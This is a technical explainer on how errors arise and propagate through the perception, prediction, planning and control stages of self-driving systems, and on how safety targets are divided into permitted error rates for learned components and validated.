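# Error attribution and validation of learned components in multi-stage autonomous systems

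## How multi-stage autonomous systems work and how errors pass through them

Most self-driving cars, and many autonomous aircraft and robots, run a pipeline of programs, or stages, that send messages to one another. Perception identifies what is around the vehicle, prediction estimates where those things will move, planning chooses what the vehicle should do, and control turns that decision into steering and braking. Localization estimates where the vehicle itself is. A stage often contains several separately built components, such as a camera detector and an object tracker in perception. Engineers write the code for some components by hand, while others are learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

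Dividing the work this way lets engineers inspect and debug each stage, as Shaw, Pennada and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), whereas a system trained as one network offers far less to inspect. The division also creates the difficulty of tracing a vehicle's crash to its source, since the mistake may lie in any stage or in several.

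### One pedestrian in the pipeline

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points, some of them on the pedestrian.

Detection comes first. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a default set-up in which two detectors work side by side. One is a neural network that finds the position, shape and class of each object, and the other is a simpler program that groups neighbouring points after the software has removed the ground. The network gives each candidate object a score, and the default model keeps those that score at least 0.35. With a lower threshold, the network would miss fewer pedestrians but report more that are not there.

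Fusion merges the detectors' results into one list. In Autoware, the tracker does this while linking each new detection to an object from earlier frames. The link gives the pedestrian an identity number and lets the tracker calculate her speed from her change of position. The tracker sends its list ten times a second, and prediction then adds her likely paths. Autoware's *Perception* defines a fixed format for the message that reaches planning. For each object, the message contains a probability that it exists, a probability for each class, a position, velocity and acceleration with their uncertainties, a shape, and the predicted paths with a confidence for each.

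Planning combines this list with the map, the traffic signals and the car's own position to produce a trajectory, a series of points with a speed and an acceleration at each. Written rules produce the trajectory by default, but Autoware's *Planning* also describes a learned planner that can replace them without changing the outgoing message. Control turns the trajectory into commands to the vehicle about 33 times a second. According to Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd*, it uses that rate because the steering takes about a quarter of a second to respond, and a much shorter interval between commands lets the controller correct itself several times in the meantime.

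Other systems run at similar speeds. Wan, Huai and colleagues report in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) that components of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, usually run at least ten times a second and some run a hundred times. At ten times a second, a simulated test of one or two minutes produces 600 to 1,200 outputs from each component, and a single planning message can hold more than a thousand numbers, so finding the wrong output by reading through them is impractical.

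### Kinds of perception error

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats the output of perception as the true world plus an error. This is convenient, because an engineer can then study the error without having to model the network that produced it. The error takes a few basic forms:

- A miss, or false negative: the pedestrian is in the road but not on the list.
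- A ghost, or false positive: the list contains a pedestrian who does not exist.
- A state error: the pedestrian is on the list with the wrong position, speed or size.
- A wrong class: the list has her as a cyclist or a post, so prediction expects her to move like one.

Delay is another form of error. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h, the positions in a list that was correct 0.3 seconds ago are now off by about four metres.

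Missed detections seem to be the worst of these errors. *HALO* (2025), which describes the safety design of an autonomous racing car, calls them highly critical because the car may do nothing to avoid an obstacle it has not detected. False detections can make a car brake needlessly. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates a false detection by how much speed the car loses in that braking, and a missed detection by how hard the car must brake later.

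Simulation suggests that ghosts can also cause crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approached. They altered the list of objects that perception passed to the driving program, and compared 9,661 altered runs with 8,695 unaltered ones. Misses, ghosts, blind regions, delays and a rotated view all raised the odds of a collision. A large state error, which multiplied every approaching car's distance from the junction by the same random factor between zero and two, made the car pass closer to the others but did not make it hit them significantly more often. The study tested only one manoeuvre at one junction, and the ranking of these errors by harm could well be different on a motorway.

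### Absorbed, passed on or enlarged

The effect of a perception error on the vehicle depends on the stages after it. Suppose the detector loses a pedestrian for three frames. The tracker estimates her position from her last known position, speed and direction, so the planner keeps receiving messages about her without a break. By default, Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* keeps a track for 1.0 second without a new detection, which is long enough to cover a brief gap. The tracker can compensate for the error only if the detector found her in the first place, and it can also keep tracking a false object after the detector has stopped reporting it.

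Other errors pass through to later stages. If perception places the pedestrian half a metre too far to the left, her predicted path starts half a metre too far to the left, and the planner leaves the wrong gap. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, gives two conditions for an upstream error to affect the vehicle. The error becomes a planning error only if it changes something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's existence, position or class. The planning error then affects the vehicle only if it changes the commanded motion and no later control or safety override cancels it. Missing a car parked beyond the next turning does no harm, for example, because the planner does not use that car.

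Errors can also grow from one stage to the next, so that an unstable label leads to a wrong path for the car. Suppose the detector classifies the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and the tracker discards her history at each change. Without that history, the system can't estimate her speed, so the prediction stage treats her as standing still and the planner steers around a place she has already left. Wan and colleagues recount much the same sequence from the official investigation of the first pedestrian death involving an automated car.

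One remedy is for each stage to pass on its uncertainty along with its output. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two pipelines that passed on different amounts of uncertainty. The one that carried perception uncertainty through to planning handled complex simulated scenarios better.

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how often an error in one stage makes the whole system fail. They took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally with the driving software Pylot and repeated them with random errors in the output of a single stage, three times for each setting.

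| Stage disturbed | Small error | Drives that failed | Large error | Drives that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (object boxes resized or shifted) | up to 10% | 3% | up to 50% | 19% |
| Prediction (path points moved) | up to 0.1 m | 1% | up to 1 m | 45% |
| Planning (path points moved) | up to 0.1 m | 3% | up to 0.5 m | 31% |

In each row, the rest of the system absorbed nearly all the small errors and many of the large ones. Comparing the rows does not show which stage is the most fragile, because a 50% error in a box and a one-metre error in a path are not equivalent.

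Working backwards from a crash is harder, because different errors can lead to crashes that look the same from outside the car. Wan and colleagues give the example of a car that runs into the one in front. Perception may have missed the front car. Prediction may not have forecast that it would brake sharply. Planning may have received a correct forecast but not slowed the car, or control may have applied the brakes too late.

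### Working as built and still wrong

Some failures are faults, in which a part does not do what its designers specified because of, for example, a bug in the code, a loose cable or a damaged chip. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) place these under functional safety. They distinguish it from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when its hardware and software run without error. They were writing about driving decisions, but the same distinction is also needed for learned perception.

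Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian because she is carrying a large umbrella and the training images contained very few umbrellas. This is a performance limitation. A programmer will not find a mistake in the code, because the computer did every calculation correctly and the network's internal numbers are exactly those that training produced. To fix the problem, engineers collect more pictures of umbrellas and retrain the network, which may then give different answers on inputs that have nothing to do with umbrellas.

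A learned component has no complete specification. A requirement such as "report every pedestrian within 50 metres" describes the street, but the component receives pixels and lidar points. A complete specification would have to define which patterns of pixels and points contain a pedestrian. No one can write that down, which is why engineers train the component on examples. A tester who knows who was in the street can use the requirement to mark an answer wrong, but can't use it to identify in advance which inputs will produce wrong answers.

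The tester needs ground truth, a reference record of the real scene, to know who was in the street. Human labellers supply it for recorded drives, and the simulator supplies it for simulated ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that large sets of ground truth are enough to check sensing offline, but not planning, because other road users react to what the car does.

An autonomous system operates in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes late, the pedestrian is nearer in the next frame, and she may have jumped back. Replaying a recording to test new software cannot show this, because the recorded pedestrian does the same thing whatever the software decides. The loop sometimes helps, as when the car gets closer and the detector finds the pedestrian in time to stop. But it also makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Shaw and colleagues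 point out that a single test scenario runs each stage hundreds or thousands of times and that the outputs keep changing later inputs, so the first mistake may happen long before the crash.

Error rates also depend on operating conditions. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, including roads, speeds and weather. A detector that rarely misses anyone at noon may miss many people in rain at night, so a miss rate means little without the conditions in which it was measured.

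### Three tasks, and two ways of testing

Showing that such a system is safe involves three tasks. The first is to turn the permitted rate of harm for the whole vehicle into an error budget, which sets a permitted error rate for each part. The second is to test each part against its share of the budget. Engineers have no specification to check a learned component against, so they must measure its error rate. The third task, error attribution, is to find the cause when the system fails, whether that means explaining a single crash or working out what share of many failures each stage caused.

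Testing the whole system, on the road or in simulation, shows that it failed but reveals much less about why. Wang and colleagues ran two programs that search for dangerous scenarios, for six hours each, and then checked which stages had erred. The first program produced 98 failures, and the researchers could trace only 51 of them to a single stage. The second produced 265, of which they could trace 75 to a single stage, including 57 to prediction and three to control. A team that relied on the second program would have learned a good deal about its prediction stage and very little about its control stage.

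Testing components in isolation gives each one a clear score but doesn't measure how they affect one another. A detector's score drops when it misses a distant car, even if that car wouldn't have affected the planner's decision. A predictor may perform worse in the full system than on the usual benchmarks, because these supply it with cleaned-up perception results, as *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) warns.

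In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) trained three predictors on hand-corrected tracks of pedestrians in surveillance video, then tested them on the output of a real tracker, whose errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. Each predictor drew regions that should have contained the pedestrian's true position 95% of the time. On footage from a street in Oxford, the three predictors' regions contained it 83%, 75% and 26% of the time.

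## Dividing a system's safety target among its stages

Engineers divide a safety target by working from the vehicle down to its parts:

1. Choose an acceptance criterion, the highest rate of harm that they will tolerate from the whole vehicle.
2. List the limitations of each stage, such as a detector that misses pedestrians or a predictor that assumes they will stand still.
3. Trace each limitation to harm by estimating how often it would lead to a crash.
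4. Allocate the budget. Each limitation gets a share of the tolerable harm, and the estimate from step 3 turns that share into a permitted error rate.

An error that rarely leads to a crash can therefore be allowed to occur more often, provided the estimate in step 3 is right. Engineers write these small rates as powers of ten, so 10⁻⁷ per hour means once in ten million hours.

### Error budgets in air navigation

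Aviation engineers were dividing safety targets among a system's parts long before anyone built a self-driving car. They call the distance between an aircraft and its intended path the total system error. According to MITRE's *Analysis of Flight Technical Error on Straight, Final Approach Segments*, this combines navigation system error, the equipment's error in locating the aircraft, with flight technical error, the pilot's or autopilot's failure to hold the path. Adams (1981), in *Avionics Certification Requirements and Procedures*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), further split navigation system error into errors of the ground station, the airborne receiver and the navigation computer.

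The usual way to combine such errors is the root-sum-square formula, in which σ is the standard deviation of each error:

σ(total) = √( σ(ground)² + σ(receiver)² + σ(computer)² + σ(pilot)² )

A designer who buys a better receiver can accept a worse computer, as long as the total error stays within its limit. But the formula holds only if the errors are independent, and Adams found from flight tests that they often were not. In light aircraft, equipment error and steering error tended to fall on opposite sides of the path, with correlations between −0.4 and −0.71. As a result, the formula overstated the total error by about 35% for one light-aircraft system and 20% for one airline system. For two errors of one nautical mile each, the formula gives a total of 1.41 miles, but with a correlation of −0.7 the true total is 0.77. The formula erred on the safe side only because the correlation was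 negative. With a correlation of +0.7, it would have understated the true total of 1.84 miles.

Aviation rules limit rare large errors separately from typical ones, because a limit on typical error does not control the rare ones. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Positioning and Navigation Systems* (2016) requires an aircraft on one common class of route to stay within one nautical mile of its path for 95% of the flight time. Manufacturers do not have to demonstrate flight technical error if they use a fixed allowance for it, which depends on whether an autopilot or a pilot is steering. The circular permits malfunctions that take the aircraft more than two nautical miles off its path without warning at a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The equipment must also alert the crew if the probability that faulty satellite signals cause a position error of more than two nautical miles exceeds 10⁻⁷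 per hour.

Integrity risk is the probability of a dangerously wrong position without a warning. Its definition uses two distances, the alert limit, which is the largest position error the operation can tolerate, and the protection level, which is the system's continuously updated estimate of how large its error could be. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system must declare itself unavailable. The dangerous case is a true error larger than the protection level, because the system then has no indication of the error. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), the tolerable integrity risk should come from a hazard analysis that covers every dangerous outcome and its probability.

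For landings, aviation engineers draw this analysis as a tree, with the target at the top and the parts below. Reid, Neish and Manning (2022) reproduce two of these trees in *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles*. The first is for fully automatic landings, where the pilot has no time to step in. Engineers therefore assume no human help and allow the navigation system to fail only once in 10⁹ approaches. The second is for landings where the pilot makes the final decision at 200 feet. Here they assume that the pilot overlooks one fault in four, and allow the system to fail once in 10⁷ approaches.

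### The same method for a car's position

Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, a study from Ford, carried the method over to cars. Their acceptance criterion was the safety of commercial flight, about a hundred times better than that of road travel per mile, which they put at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. US records show one fatal crash for every 172 that the police record. They rounded this to one fatal crash per hundred failures and split the remaining risk equally between the vehicle's hardware, such as brakes and tyres, and the driving system:

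2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile = 10⁻² × (10⁻⁸ hardware failures + 10⁻⁸ driving-system failures per mile)

The paper allocates localization 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, a tenth of the driving system's share, because localization errors affect planning and control. It takes this to be about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at normal road speeds. The one-tenth figure is a judgement, and the paper presents it as one possible allocation. The hardware half has better evidence behind it, since US crash records imply about 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile today, within a factor of four of the target.

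They derived the alert limit from the dimensions of the road and the car. A car 2.1 metres wide in a 3.6-metre motorway lane has 0.75 metres to spare on each side, which the curve of the road reduces to 0.72. They reserved part of this for errors in the car's heading, leaving 0.57 metres for sideways position error. They also required the error to stay under 0.20 metres for 95% of the time. The two figures are consistent if errors follow a normal distribution, in which the one-in-10⁸ error is about 2.9 times the 95% error. They acknowledge that real position errors may well not follow this distribution. A car could then meet the 0.20-metre requirement and still leave its lane far more often than the budget permits.

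### From permitted harm to permitted misses

Tracing a localization error to harm is fairly simple, because a car that is wrong about its lane is in danger almost at once. A missed pedestrian may be standing on the pavement, or the car may detect her in time on the next frame. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault, includes an example that deals with this through a chain of probabilities. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, turn the chain into a sum over every limitation of every stage:

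rate of harm = Σ P(limitation) × P(relevant scene | limitation) × P(uncontrollable | relevant scene) × P(severe harm | uncontrollable)

The vertical bar means "given". For a missed pedestrian, the first term is how often the detector misses one. The second is the probability that the miss can lead to a crash because the pedestrian is in the car's path. The third is the probability that nobody can prevent the crash, and the fourth is the probability that the crash causes the kind of harm the acceptance criterion covers.

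ISO 21448 allows several grounds for choosing the criterion, including that the new system be at least as safe as existing ones or that its risk be as low as is reasonably practicable. Yu and colleagues use the record of human drivers. They take two figures from Mario Berk's 2019 doctoral thesis, 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from US accident rates and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from German motorways. The US figure only makes sense as a rate of deaths, because the 1.18 deaths per 100 million miles quoted by Reid and colleagues equal 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 58 miles per hour, while crashes of all kinds are about 160 times more common. The last factor in the chain therefore has to be the probability of a death, and using the probability of any injury instead would make the budget too strict.

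Suppose a team adopts the German figure and allocates 60% of it to missed objects, leaving 40% for ghosts, state errors and the other stages. Misses may then cause at most 9 × 10⁻⁸ severe accidents per hour. Suppose also that one miss in a hundred happens in a relevant scene, one in ten of those is uncontrollable, and one in five uncontrollable cases ends in severe harm. One miss in 5,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002) then causes severe harm, so the detector may miss an object at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, or about once in 2,200 hours.

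The factor of 0.01 is the easiest to get wrong. It is the share of *misses* that fall in risky scenes, which can be much larger than the share of *driving* that is risky. Night rain, for example, makes pedestrians harder to detect and lengthens the car's stopping distance. If 1% of driving is risky and the detector misses objects eleven times as often there as elsewhere, 10% of its misses fall in risky scenes. The permitted rate then drops to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 22,000 hours. Yu and colleagues estimate the factor as the fraction of scenes in recordings of human traffic that are relevant. This is the share of driving, which equals the share of misses only if the detector misses objects equally often in risky and safe scenes.

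An earlier paper, *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril and colleagues, 2022), related the mean time between perception errors to the mean time between vehicle failures. According to Yu and colleagues, a target of 10⁻⁵ vehicle failures per hour allowed fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour under this model. They object that the model covers only misses, not ghosts or errors in speed.

| Budget | Target for the vehicle | Permitted error of the part | Errors assumed to end in the harm counted |
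|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues, localization | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile | 10⁻⁹ failures per mile | 1 in 100 |
| Oboril and colleagues, misses | 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 in 5 |
| Example above, misses spread evenly | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour | 1 in 5,000 |
| Example above, misses clustered | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 in 500 |

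The values in the last column differ partly because the budgets cover different events, and a vehicle failure does not always hurt someone. A reviewer should still look at that column before the permitted rates, because a team can make almost any detector acceptable by choosing small enough factors.

### Limits on position error

Yu and colleagues put only some perception errors through the chain. They sort errors into existence uncertainty (missed objects and false detections), state uncertainty and class uncertainty. They appear to have swapped the definitions of the last two. The paper defines state uncertainty as doubt about an object's type and class uncertainty as doubt about its physical quantities, but then uses both terms in their usual senses. They treat a wrong class as a source of state error because it affects prediction.

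For state errors, they set a maximum size instead of a permitted rate. They simulated a car that keeps the minimum following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. The rules assume the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for a short reaction time and only then brakes:

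d = v(rear)·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v(rear) + a·ρ)² / 2b − v(front)² / 2b

Here the reaction time ρ is 0.75 seconds, the acceleration a is 3 m/s² and the braking b is 6 m/s² for both cars. A car at 130 km/h following one at 80 km/h must stay at least 109.4 metres behind it. If both are travelling at 80 km/h, 26.3 metres is enough.

Now suppose perception reports the front car as farther away than it is. The rear car's measured gap is 109.4 metres, but the real gap is shorter, so it hits the front car before it can stop. Yu and colleagues accepted a speed difference of up to 50 km/h on impact and found by simulation that this allows a position error of 17 metres. A hand calculation gives a similar limit, because a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h. When both cars start at 80 km/h, they are both still braking when they collide, and the speed difference stays at about 24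 km/h or less however large the position error is. The faster case therefore sets the limit. Yu and colleagues used a similar argument to limit the error in the front car's speed to about 10 km/h.

These limits are easy to test, but they leave some harm out of the budget. Yu and colleagues drop the probability of state errors from the sum once the errors are within their limits, so a crash at 45 km/h that follows from a permitted position error doesn't count toward the target, however often it happens. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the target is defined. If it is defined in terms of deaths, it should include some share of 45 km/h crashes.

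### Miss rates by distance

A miss at 30 metres is more dangerous than one at 180, so Yu and colleagues divided the road ahead into eight bands of 25 metres and gave each its own permitted miss rate. They took motorway recordings of one car following another, made the rear car blind to the front one for up to a second or more, and counted the scenes that ended in a collision. In the largest share of these, the front car was 25 to 50 metres ahead. They then searched for the set of rates that would keep the total within 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and take the least driving to verify.

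For misses lasting one second, the limit was 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 metres and 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ from 25 to 50 metres. It rose steadily with distance to 1.56 × 10⁻³ from 175 to 200 metres, about 300 times the limit for the nearest band. Separate limits for each distance are much more useful to a detector team than a single limit, which would be too strict far away or too loose nearby.

The calculation behind these figures makes two simplifications with opposite effects. It uses the target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ without dividing it by the probabilities of an uncontrollable scene and of severe harm, so it counts every collision as fatal and makes the limits stricter than necessary. It also assigns the entire target to misses and none to ghosts, which makes the limits looser. Yu and colleagues leave out ghosts because, they argue, a car following the safe-distance rules responds to them with little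 risk of collision, but Nascimento and colleagues found that ghosts raised the odds of a collision at a junction. The recordings also show cars on motorways and no pedestrians, so they don't support applying the limits to city streets.

### Sharing a requirement between lidar and camera

The limit for a distance band applies to the whole perception module. In the system that Yu and colleagues studied, that module consists of a camera detector, a lidar detector and a tracker that merges their output. To decide how good each detector has to be, they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Each player receives the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the players could have joined:

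φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of players that excludes player i. Here |S| is the number of players in S, n is the total number of players, and v is the result that a group achieves.

Suppose a hypothetical tracker misses 10% of objects. Perfecting only the camera detector would cut this to 8%, perfecting only the lidar detector would cut it to 3%, and perfecting both would cut it to zero. Perfecting the camera detector therefore removes 2 percentage points if done first and 3 if done after the lidar detector, an average of 2.5. Perfecting the lidar detector removes 7 if done first and 8 if done second, an average of 7.5. The main advantage of this method is that the two averages add up to the full 10 points. It also doesn't require knowing how the tracker combines its inputs.

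Yu and colleagues treated the miss rate, ghost rate and box accuracy of the lidar and camera detectors as six players in a Shapley value calculation. They replaced varying proportions of the detections with correct ones from human labels, ran the tracker each time, and fitted a weighted linear model whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The lidar detector's miss rate had nearly eight times as much influence on the tracker's misses as the camera detector's. The resulting requirements were therefore stricter for lidar, with a miss rate of at most 3.49%, compared with 9.67% for the camera.

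The ranking is plausible, but the exact requirements are much less reliable. The tracker missed 4.8% of objects with the original detectors, and the target for the 25-to-50-metre band is numerically about 8,000 times smaller. A straight line fitted to changes of a few percentage points cannot be accurate that close to zero. A Shapley value is also an average, so it hides the case that matters most here, in which both detectors miss the same object.

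The paper's own check is inconclusive. With the detectors adjusted to meet their requirements, the tracker missed objects at a rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame of video, and Yu and colleagues conclude that this meets the limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. But the measured rate is the larger number even before conversion to hours, and at ten frames per second it amounts to about five missed frames every hour. To compare it with the limit, they would have to work out how often consecutive missed frames add up to a miss lasting a full second.

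How often a component can be allowed to fail depends heavily on whether its errors are independent, as a braking example in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) shows. A car drives at constant speed towards stationary obstacles and brakes as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold. The expected number of collisions is the number of obstacles times the probability of hitting each one. Suppose the car may hit one obstacle in 100,000, and its detector gets five frames of each obstacle before it is too late to stop. If the detector fails independently on each frame, it can fail on one frame in ten, because 0.1⁵ is 10⁻⁵. If it fails on all five frames whenever it fails on one, it can fail on only one obstacle in 100,000. Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend assuming the worse case unless the data rule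 it out, so that the vehicle will meet its target if the component meets its requirement.

### When adding the risks is safe

Both the chain of probabilities and the aviation-style tree add up the risks from different limitations. This is valid even if the limitations are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound, or Boole's inequality). If fog causes both a miss and a localization error in the same crash, the sum counts that crash twice and overstates the risk. The sum is therefore a safe upper bound for stages in series, where any one failure is enough to cause harm, and unlike the root-sum-square formula, it does not assume independence. With redundant channels, however, harm requires all of them to fail, and engineers multiply the probabilities.

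But the sum covers only the harm on the list. A crash that needs two errors, each tolerable on its own, is left out unless someone lists the pair as a separate entry. The limits of Yu and colleagues allow such a crash. Suppose the car at 130 km/h overestimates the distance to the front car by 17 metres and estimates the front car's speed as 90 km/h when it is 80. Each error is within its limit. The speed error shortens the following distance by another 11 metres, so the car has 28 metres less road than it needs. With the same braking figures, it hits the front car at about 66 km/h instead of 50.

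Reid and colleagues avoided this by making position, heading and map errors share a single alert limit, so that a larger allowance for one leaves less for the others. The same approach would work for errors in distance and speed. It is harder to apply when the two errors arise in different stages, such as a late detection followed by a slightly too optimistic forecast, because no single distance measures both.

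### Planning as a negligible risk

Yu and colleagues' method sums the contributions of perception, planning and the actuators that move the vehicle. They then assume that planning and the actuators contribute almost nothing, because both are mostly deterministic and engineers can verify them thoroughly in simulation. Oboril and colleagues also leave out planning errors, because they assume the safe-distance rules guarantee safe driving.

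A deterministic planner gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues tested three models of driving behaviour, with perfect perception, on 334 recorded scenes in which another car cut in. One of the three, a model of a careful human driver from a United Nations regulation, crashed in three scenes that the real drivers had survived. Yu and colleagues also tested the safe-distance rules on car-following, and some scenes ended in a collision even without a miss.

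Studies of Apollo and Autoware have also found more bugs in planning than in any other stage. Bug counts do not measure the rate of harm, because planning has a lot of code and developers easily find its mistakes in simulation, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the assumption that planning contributes almost nothing to harm. Learned planners, like the one Autoware offers, further weaken that assumption because engineers cannot verify them against written rules.

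Any share of the target that is given to planning has to come from the other stages. If planning takes half, perception's permitted miss rates have to fall by half overall. Those rates also depend on how the planner drives. Fewer misses lead to crashes when the car keeps a longer distance, so the same detector can be good enough for one planner and not for another.

### Probabilities that depend on the vehicle

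Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, raise a broader form of this objection against the example in ISO 21448. They argue that the later factors in the chain, which the example treats as known from field data, depend on the system under test. In their illustration, plates of ice slide off the roof of a truck. How often a car is behind a truck depends on whether its route planner prefers motorways and on whether its makers restrict it to traffic jams. A team that takes this figure from human driving therefore has to justify it for its own vehicle and check it again after changing the route planner.

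They also find that the standard's formula includes only one path to each harm, although there are usually several. The ice can injure passengers because the car was following too closely, or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. Because the one path in the formula receives the whole budget, the real total can exceed the target. Their replacement adds up every combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, which gives an upper bound of the kind described above.

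Putze and colleagues' remaining criticism concerns the conditions on each probability. In the standard's formula, the probability of severe harm depends only on the situation having become uncontrollable. But an uncontrollable situation at 130 km/h is far more likely to kill someone than one at 30 km/h, so the probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain. Yu and colleagues cite this criticism and do add up several limitations, but their last two factors keep the criticized form. The corrected formula needs separate estimates for each combination of conditions, and Putze and colleagues leave open how to obtain them.

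BMW took a different approach for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) complain that ISO 21448 calls for breaking a vehicle-level criterion down into component performance but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in vehicles, takes that breakdown as given. In their framework, engineers measure the uncertainties of the components and the traffic, then simulate the whole system many times with values drawn from those measurements to estimate the remaining risk, which they compare with the criterion. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the uncertainties that affect the estimate most, and so the components most worth improving.

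Because each simulated drive can contain several errors, this method can detect crashes caused by two errors that would each be tolerable alone, provided the model reproduces how the errors occur together. Werling and colleagues warn that they simplified the numbers in their published examples, so outsiders can follow the method but can't check the safety budget of the car BMW sells.

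## Testing a component: which errors to count and how much data is needed

Once a component has a permitted error rate, its developers have to show that it stays below that rate. Most mistakes in a detector's output never affect the car, so the developers have to decide which ones count. They also need enough data to show that those mistakes are rare.

### Average precision

Computer-vision researchers usually score a detector by its average precision. They run it on labelled recordings and match each reported box to a labelled object of the same class. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the detector's score threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

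AP = ∫ precision(r) dr, for recall r from 0 to 1

A perfect detector has an AP of 1. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP.

Benchmarks differ on what counts as a match. In KITTI, an older benchmark, the part that the two boxes share must make up at least 70% of the space they cover together. nuScenes, a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore, uses the distance between the boxes' centres instead. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, its mAP is an average over four distance limits, from 0.5 to 4 metres. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) gives this mAP half the weight and the quality of the matched boxes the other half:

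NDS = 1/10 × [ 5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e)) ]

The sum runs over five average errors e, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked.

Neither formula includes the self-driving car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a parked car far in the distance lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. Scoring each class separately does not solve this, because missing a pedestrian in the road still counts the same as missing one on a distant pavement. If the test set contains as many cars as pedestrians, missing the pedestrian in the road also counts the same as missing the distant parked car.

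Average precision covers every score threshold, but a car uses only one, such as the 0.35 in Autoware's default model, so a detector can raise its average precision by improving at thresholds that no car uses. The nuScenes rules also exclude labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a pedestrian whom those sensors failed to register does not count as a miss.

The score also does not measure delay. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) reports tests in which mAP stayed at 100 while growing delays lowered the car's simulated driving score. Delays can also cause misses. Pham, Costa and colleagues write in *ADPerf* that a system running at ten frames per second drops any frame that takes more than 100 milliseconds to process. They altered lidar scans so that detectors reported more objects, which lengthened average detection time by up to 11.5 milliseconds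 and raised the share of dropped frames by 9%.

### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

An alternative is to weigh each error by how much it worsens the car's decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define this through Q(s, a), the planner's rating of action a in scene s. The planner chooses the action π(ŝ) that has the highest rating in ŝ, the scene that perception reports. The tester then rates that action in the true scene s and compares it with the best one available:

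P[ Q(s, π(ŝ)) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The probability that the chosen action is worse than the best one by more than ε must be at most δ. The paper calls a sensing system that meets this condition probably approximately correct, or PAC, a term from learning theory. A team can set several pairs of ε and δ, for example to allow small losses fairly often and large ones almost never.

A car travelling at 30 m/s has to start braking at 3 m/s² if another car is standing 150 metres ahead in its lane, but doesn't have to brake if that car is on the roadside. A sideways error of five metres, only about 3% of the distance, can make one case look like the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways errors in lane widths. They also show that if the planner's ratings change by at most L for each unit of error, a system is PAC whenever its errors stay below ε/L with probability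 1 − δ. A tester can check that condition from the objects' positions alone.

The definition judges each frame separately, so missing a car 100 metres away in a single frame counts as an error, though they concede it would hardly affect the ride. They use this definition for comfort. For safety, they count only errors that make perception treat a dangerous situation as safe, or a safe one as dangerous.

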